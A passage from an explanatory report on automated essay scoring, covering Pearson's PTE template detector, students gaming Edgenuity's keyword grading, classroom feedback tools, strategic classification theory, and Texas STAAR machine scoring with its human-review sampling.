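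They then added templates found online to the list and developed software to find others in candidates' essays. Hughes and Clesham describe this kind of software, which compares many responses and extracts the wording they share. Staff then remove from the results ordinary phrases that anyone might use, such as "in conclusion". Pearson also updated the detector. Detection rose sharply with each release, then fell as coaches changed their templates. Samant and colleagues compare the pattern to spam filtering, where senders keep changing their messages to get past the filter.

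This is a feedback loop in a live test. Pearson observed the detection rate fall, new templates appear and the rate rise again after each update. The timing and the online discussion are strong but indirect evidence that the detector caused candidates to switch templates. This evidence concerns only the detector. Human ratings also train the software that scores the essays, so templates that raters failed to recognise could have trained it to reward memorised text, but Samant and colleagues did not study this.

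Their graph of the cycle covers several months, but they withheld the dates and percentages as commercially sensitive, so nobody outside Pearson can tell whether the peaks are getting lower. If successive releases flagged 12%, 10% and 8% of essays, the detector might be discouraging templates, whereas a steady 12% would suggest that it only makes candidates switch templates. A more sensitive model would also produce a spike, even if no candidate had switched. Pearson could check by running the latest detector on essays from before the first release, if it still has them. If the newer templates were rare then and common later, candidates must have switched.

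A low detection rate may also mean that the detector is missing templates that few people share. TOEFL Resources points out that some Korean students pay tutors to write templates for them alone, which would not appear online or in many candidates' essays. The detector may therefore mainly catch candidates who rely on free material and miss those who can afford a private tutor.

### Has coaching changed?

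Samant and colleagues are encouraged by the advice they have seen since the first release. Online videos increasingly tell candidates that a template alone won't earn a high score, and that they should write about the actual question, fill the template's gaps with more than single words and avoid mistakes.

Samant and colleagues did not count the videos. The advice is also a way to make a template harder to detect. If a candidate puts one word in each of the four gaps in the template described earlier, 2% of the essay's words are their own. Ten words in each gap raise the share to 15%, which leaves 85% of the essay memorised. Writing four correct and relevant clauses takes some English, so the essay then shows a little more of the candidate's ability.

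Coaching sites show the same mixture. Prepex's *PTE templates and response frameworks* warns that memorised sentences can lose content marks if they don't match the question, but it also offers free templates to use as a skeleton. Vision Language Experts' *PTE Templates* says that detection has improved. These are only two examples, but they suggest that advice on using templates has changed more than the practice of selling or sharing them.

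Independent interviews give limited support to the claim. For *Face validity and washback effects of the shortened PTE Academic*, Wang, Zheng and Zou (2024) interviewed four PTE trainers in mainland China. One trainer dated the interview to nearly two years after Pearson shortened the test in November 2021, so the detector was already in use. Three of the four had shifted their teaching towards tasks that templates can't solve, but they attributed this to the shorter test having fewer tasks suited to templates. One said that the number of pictures to describe had dropped from six or seven to about three. The courses still aimed at high scores rather than better English.

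The same researchers also interviewed ten Chinese candidates for *A Case Study of Washback and Test Preparation of the New Version* (Zou, Zheng and Wang, 2025). They found that memorising templates was still common and that preparation classes supplied the templates. The journal received the paper in April 2024, so it can't cover anything that happened later. Neither study is large enough to measure a trend. Trainers and candidates also may not know that a detector prompted the advice they follow.

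### Human raters join the machine

On 7 August 2025, Pearson began using human raters alongside the software to score content in seven of the test's 22 question types, including the essay. If the two scores differ, a second person decides, according to Pearson's *PTE changes 2025*. Human raters also review an essay's structure and range of language, while the software still scores every response.

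This should catch some essays that the detector misses, particularly those that barely address the question. It is less likely to catch a good template that the rater has not seen before. If one essay in 500 uses a particular template, a rater who reads 100 essays a day will see it about once every five days and may not remember it.

Pearson's earlier solution for two speaking tasks was to show raters the detector's findings. In the system Hughes and Clesham describe for 2024, raters see a label reporting significant, some, or little to no evidence of memorised text, and the detector learns from their decisions. The label helps raters recognise listed templates, but it could sway their judgement, as seeing e-rater's score could. A new template gets the label "little to no evidence", so a rater may pass it, and the detector would then learn to accept it. It is unclear whether essay raters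 now see such a label. Pearson tells candidates on its page about the 2025 changes that a rater sees only the response, but this may mean only that raters don't see names or photographs.

Hughes and Clesham tested the combined system on the speaking scores of 998 people in a 2024 field test, where raters did not see the labels. The scores correlated at 0.95 with those from the earlier system. This suggests that human scoring makes little difference to most candidates' scores, but it is weak evidence about templates, since people in a field test probably have less reason to recite one.

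Candidates who think their essay wrongly got zero can ask Pearson for a rescore, which human raters now do without the software. The share of zeros these raters overturn would be a useful check on the detector, though candidates who know they used a template are less likely to ask for a rescore.

Pearson does not appear to have published detection rates or essay scores from before and after August 2025. Pearson's *What strategies improve English test performance?* assures candidates that scores do not reflect the use of templates, but nobody outside the company can check this without those figures. A comparison of scores would still be hard to interpret, because Australia's new score requirements for visas took effect on the same day as the new scoring and may have changed who takes the test and how hard candidates prepare. Candidates applying to British universities faced the new scoring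 but not the Australian requirements, so a similar fall in template use among them would suggest that the scoring caused it.

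## Classroom and state-test scoring: how students adapt and which essays humans still read

Automatic markers often return a score at once, so a student can work out in a few attempts what earns marks. In September 2020 the technology news site *The Verge* reported the case of Lazare Simmons, a 12-year-old taking a history course on the online teaching platform Edgenuity. As Fox Business' *Students outwit remote-learning algorithm to boost grades* retells it, he got 50% on his first assignment less than a second after submitting his answers. His mother studied the correct answers the platform showed afterwards and concluded that the software was searching for keywords. Lazare then answered each question with two long sentences and a string of loosely related words. For a question about how Constantinople's location strengthened the Byzantine Empire, the words included "caravan", "ship" and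 "India", according to Techdirt's *Students, Parents Figure Out School Is Using AI To Grade Exams*.

Where Edgenuity's software graded by keyword, an answer got 100% if it contained at least one keyword and zero if it contained none, according to the company's website, as quoted in The Independent. Privacy International's *Students and parents learn to game Edgenuity algorithmic grading system* adds that some students got full marks by copying the question into the answer box, presumably because the question contained a keyword. More than 20,000 US schools were using the platform, though short written answers made up only a small part of the work. Teachers could review the marks, but students complained that teachers didn't seem to do so.

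These reports show that students changed their answers because of the scoring. They contain no evidence that Edgenuity trained or evaluated anything on those answers, so nobody has observed a complete feedback loop. An administrator could complete the loop just by taking the rising marks as proof that a course was working.

### Do higher scores mean better writing?

Other classroom tools let students revise their essays after seeing a score. In Project Topeka, a US programme for students aged about 12 to 14, students wrote an argumentative essay, received a machine score with comments, and could resubmit as often as their teacher allowed. The software scored four aspects of each essay from 1 to 4, for a total between 4 and 16. In *Automated Essay Scoring in Middle School Writing*, Greene Nolan and Vang (2023) analysed scores from the 2021–22 school year.

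| Comparison | Students | Average change in machine score |
|---|---|---|
| First topic: first draft to final draft | 958 | +2.21 |
| Second topic: first draft to final draft | 434 | +1.93 |
| First draft on first topic to first draft on second topic | 590 | +0.67 |

The change between the two first drafts is the best measure of learning here, because students wrote both without feedback. It is less than a third of the gain from revising the first essay. Some of that gap is natural, since a revised essay will usually be better than a first attempt at a new topic. Even the 0.67 is uncertain, because the study had no comparison group, the students were also having ordinary lessons, and some topics produced higher scores than others. The students with the lowest first scores gained most, but chance would produce part of this pattern, because someone who does unusually badly once will usually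 do better next time.

Sixteen teachers then each scored ten essays by other teachers' students. Their scores averaged 7.61, compared with 8.80 for the software. The gap was widest for language and style, at 0.53 points, and was not statistically significant for the essay's central claim. One teacher noticed that the software highlighted transition words even where the ideas on either side didn't connect. Some teachers had tried to work out how to trick the software, or had asked their students to try.

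Greene Nolan and Vang don't report whether the gap between the machine's scores and the teachers' was larger for final drafts than for first drafts. That comparison would help to distinguish better writing from writing tailored to the software. If, for example, revising raised the machine's score by two points but the teachers' by only half a point, the teachers' scores would not reflect most of the gain.

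Human judges did assess the results of another tool, Writing Pal, which scores practice essays and teaches a strategy for whatever it finds weakest. In *Strategy Uptake in Writing Pal* (Butterfuss, Roscoe and colleagues, 2022), 56 high school students wrote an essay, spent four sessions with the program and then wrote another essay without its help. Trained raters scored both essays from 1 to 6. The average rose from 3.2 to 3.5, and only weaker readers improved. A separate reading test had identified the weaker readers, so chance is a less likely explanation than in Topeka. But the study had no control group, and writing an essay a day for six days may have helped by itself.

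A student can also follow a program's advice without improving the essay much. Wang, Matsumura and colleagues (2022), in *Contributions to Research on Automated Writing Scoring and Feedback Systems*, describe eRevise, which teaches younger students to support an argument with evidence from a text. When students revised, they followed the program's advice to cite more evidence and give more specific details. Their overall score for using evidence rose only from 2.62 to 2.72 out of 4, a difference that could be due to chance, although about a fifth of them already had the top score. Classes improved more where teachers discussed the writing with students, so part of any gain may be the teachers' work. This study had no comparison group either. A stronger trial would randomly assign classes to use a tool or not, then have people mark a new essay from every student without knowing who had used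 the tool.

### Which effort a scoring rule rewards

Researchers have a theory of how people respond to a known scoring rule. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2016), in *Strategic Classification*, describe a game in which a decision-maker publishes a rule and people then change their features if the result is worth the cost. Someone with features x chooses new features y to maximise

- f(y) − c(x, y)

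where f(y) is the value of the resulting decision and c(x, y) is the cost of the change. A decision-maker who expects this can set a higher threshold or rely on features that are expensive to fake. In this model, changing your features never changes what you deserve, so every response is gaming.

In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2019) study which kinds of effort a scoring rule rewards, including effort worth encouraging. Suppose an essay scorer measures phrasing and argument. An hour of memorising phrases adds 3 points to phrasing. An hour of practising argument adds 2 points to argument and 1 to phrasing, because students who argue more clearly also phrase things better.

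| | Weights: phrasing 0.6, argument 0.4 | Weights: phrasing 0.4, argument 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| An hour of memorising | 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 | 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 |
| An hour of practice | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4 | 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 2 = 1.6 |

A student who wants the highest score will memorise if phrasing has more weight than argument, and practise if argument has more. If phrasing has weight w and argument has weight 1 − w, memorising earns 3w and practice earns 2 − w, so practice earns more when w is below 0.5.

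New weights can't always solve the problem. Kleinberg and Raghavan show that no such rule can encourage an activity if people can get at least the same measured features with less effort in another way. For example, Edgenuity's software checked some answers only for keywords, which students could supply faster by typing a list than by writing an explanation. Changing the number of points would have made no difference, so the platform needed to measure something else or have a teacher read the answers.

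Memorising and practising both change the data. Suppose human raters use the same weights as the machine, 0.6 and 0.4, but give no credit for memorised phrases.

| After an hour of | Phrasing | Argument | Machine score | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorising | +3 | 0 | +1.8 | 0 |
| Practice | +1 | +2 | +1.4 | +1.4 |

Phrasing improves in both cases, so a check for drift in the inputs could flag either one. The testing company can tell them apart using the human scores. When students write better because they practiced, the scorer is still accurate and the company should not change it. Adjusting the scores to keep the average constant would take away the credit students earned for real improvement.

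Once students have memorised text, the company should retrain on new human scores, which would reduce the weight on phrasing, or add a feature that memorised text doesn't raise. Retraining may not fix the problem permanently. Once that weight falls below 0.5 and students turn to practice, good phrasing again tends to accompany good argument, and the next retraining could raise the weight.

A company can look for such weaknesses before students find them. *Auditing an Automatic Grading Model with deep Reinforcement Learning* describes a program that learns to revise students' answers until an automatic grader marks them highly. The researchers then look for revised answers that don't deserve the high mark. This shows which tricks would work, but not whether students use them.

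### Texas: a machine score for every answer

Texas uses automatic scoring on a much larger scale in STAAR, its state tests for schoolchildren, which affect the ratings of schools and districts. In 2023 the state redesigned the tests to include six to seven times as many written answers. Having people score them all would have cost an extra $15–20 million a year, according to News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests*. Since December 2023, software has scored most of the written answers.

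Texas trained its scoring engine on 3,000 answers that had gone through two rounds of human scoring (The Texas Tribune, 2024). The engine gives every new answer a score and a confidence value, which estimates how likely the score is to match a human's. Some answers then go to human scorers, whose score replaces the engine's. People scored 28% of the 9.7 million reading and writing answers covered in the Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*.

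| | Short answers | Essays |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to people at random | 9.8% | 9.0% |
| Sent because the answer looked unusual | 1.6% | 3.7% |
| Sent because the engine's confidence was low | 16.3% | 16.5% |
| Given zero automatically, with no human reading | 1.8% | 10.0% |

The first machine-scored tests caused a dispute. The Dallas Express reports that about eight in ten written answers on the late 2023 English II test got zero. State officials denied that the scoring engine was to blame and pointed to other causes, including the large number of students retaking the exam, according to Bot Mutiny's *Texas STAAR Rescoring Requests Nearly Triple as Schools Challenge Computer Grading* (2026).

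The spring 2024 results partly support the state. In the random sample, which people scored without seeing the engine's scores, the engine gave zero for ideas less often than people did on all eight essay questions (for example, 21% against 23% for the tenth-grade essay). The marking guide is also strict, since an essay with zero for ideas automatically gets zero for language.

But this comparison leaves out the December 2023 tests and the automatic zeros, which went to about 320,000 essays in spring 2024. Most of those essays had fewer than nine words or almost completely matched the question or reading passage. The agency's percentages imply that it set the automatic zeros aside before drawing the random sample, so the random check could not have found a mistake among them.

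The argument continued in 2026, when requests for human rescoring tripled from the year before, according to Menchaca's *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year* (2026). Bot Mutiny lists 2,758 requests in spring 2024, 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026. The state raised more than 13,300 reading scores, about one for every five requests. The Gilmer Mirror's *After rescoring STAAR exams, 11 Texas districts seeing A-F grades improve* (2026) reports that about 27,200 students received extra credit after rescoring. Small changes can matter because the state has taken over four school districts since October 2025 because of low scores, according to The Austin Chronicle.

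Schools choose which answers to send for a second reading and presumably pick those whose scores look too low, so many of those scores will rise whoever gave them. These figures therefore don't show that the engine marks too harshly. People had given 42% of the scores that the state raised, although they score only about a quarter of all answers. But many of the answers they get are difficult, so this doesn't show that people mark more harshly than the engine either.

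### Which answers get a new human score

Sending uncertain answers to people is a sensible use of their time, but it means the engine's own output determines which answers get a new label, and those answers aren't typical. On one seventh-grade reading question, marked out of 2, people gave the low-confidence answers an average of 1.29, while the engine gave them 1.07. Anyone who checked only those answers would conclude that the engine was too strict by 0.22 points. In the random sample, both averages were 1.22, so adding 0.22 to every score would have made most students' scores too high.

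The opposite error, in which the engine looks more accurate than it is, is harder to notice. Suppose 900 of 10,000 essays follow a memorised pattern that the engine overrates by two points with high confidence, so it sends none of them to human readers. It sends 1,000 other essays instead. Its scores for those 1,000, and for the remaining essays, are right on average. Comparing the engine's scores with the human scores would then show an average error of zero, although the average across all 10,000 essays is 0.18 points. A model retrained on the 1,000 essays would have no examples showing that the pattern deserves a lower score, whereas a random sample of 1,000 would contain about 90. Judging a sepsis alert only on untreated patients causes a similar bias.

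Texas retrains its engine on part of the random sample, not on the low-confidence answers. In spring 2024, the state's contractor refitted the model for each question a few days after testing ended, then rescored all the answers. The refitting used about 182,000 short answers and 50,000 essays, all scored by humans independently of the engine.

This avoids the worst of the selection problem, but the training data were not a representative sample of all answers. They included only answers whose human scores had come back early, which was 17% of the randomly chosen essays and 6% for the tenth-grade question. Most were answers on which two raters had agreed, so difficult cases were scarce. The contractor also checked the new models on the whole random sample, and they met the agency's standards, but that sample included the answers used for training.

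Current practice is less clear. The Texas Education Agency told The Austin Chronicle that it pauses scoring, reprograms the engine and rescores the affected answers if the engine doesn't match human scoring well enough. Retraining may therefore now happen only when a problem appears. The most recent study of STAAR essay scoring on the agency's list of reports appears to be from spring 2024.

Retraining the engine on live answers completes a feedback loop if the engine changes how students write, but there is little evidence on whether it does. The teachers' union Texas AFT warns that teachers may feel compelled to teach formulaic writing that suits the software, but this is a prediction. An Austin teacher told the Chronicle that she thought she had used AI to score one practice essay, so that students could see feedback from the kind of evaluator they would face.

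People score all of the Spanish-language tests, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023), so those tests could provide a comparison. If formulaic phrases became more common after 2023 in English essays but not in Spanish ones, the scoring engine would be a plausible cause, though the students who take the two versions differ.

### How many essays people need to read

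As with e-rater, the remedy for selective labels is a random sample that people always score without seeing the machine's score. It should include essays that would otherwise get an automatic zero. To detect a general shift, the sample can be small, because each essay has two scores and the analyst needs only the difference between them. If both sets of scores have a standard deviation of σ and a correlation of r, the standard deviation of the difference is

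- s = √(2σ²(1 − r))

Texas marks the ideas in an essay from 0 to 6. There σ is about 2, and the agency's measure of agreement, which is close to a correlation in this case, is about 0.88. That gives s = √(2 × 4 × 0.12), or about 0.98 points. For an 80% chance of detecting a shift of d points at the usual 5% significance level, the number of essays needed is

- n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / d²

Detecting a shift of half a point takes about 30 essays if the company already knows the normal gap between machine and human scores from a large earlier sample. Otherwise, it takes about 60 essays from each period. Comparing only the average human scores from two periods would take about 250 essays from each, and the result couldn't separate a change in the machine's accuracy from a change in how well students write.

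It takes about 3,000 essays to detect a half-point shift in one essay out of ten, which moves the average by 0.05 points. Texas had people score roughly 30,000 to 42,000 randomly chosen essays for each question, which is more than enough.

How analysts divide the sample matters more. The agency compared engine and human scores by sex, ethnicity, family income and whether students were still learning English, and the essay scores met its standards for every group. A memorised pattern could spread through all of these groups, so analysts would also need to compare essays with similar wording. Even then, if the raters don't recognise a template and overrate it as the machine does, which can happen with the Pearson test, a random sample will show no gap.
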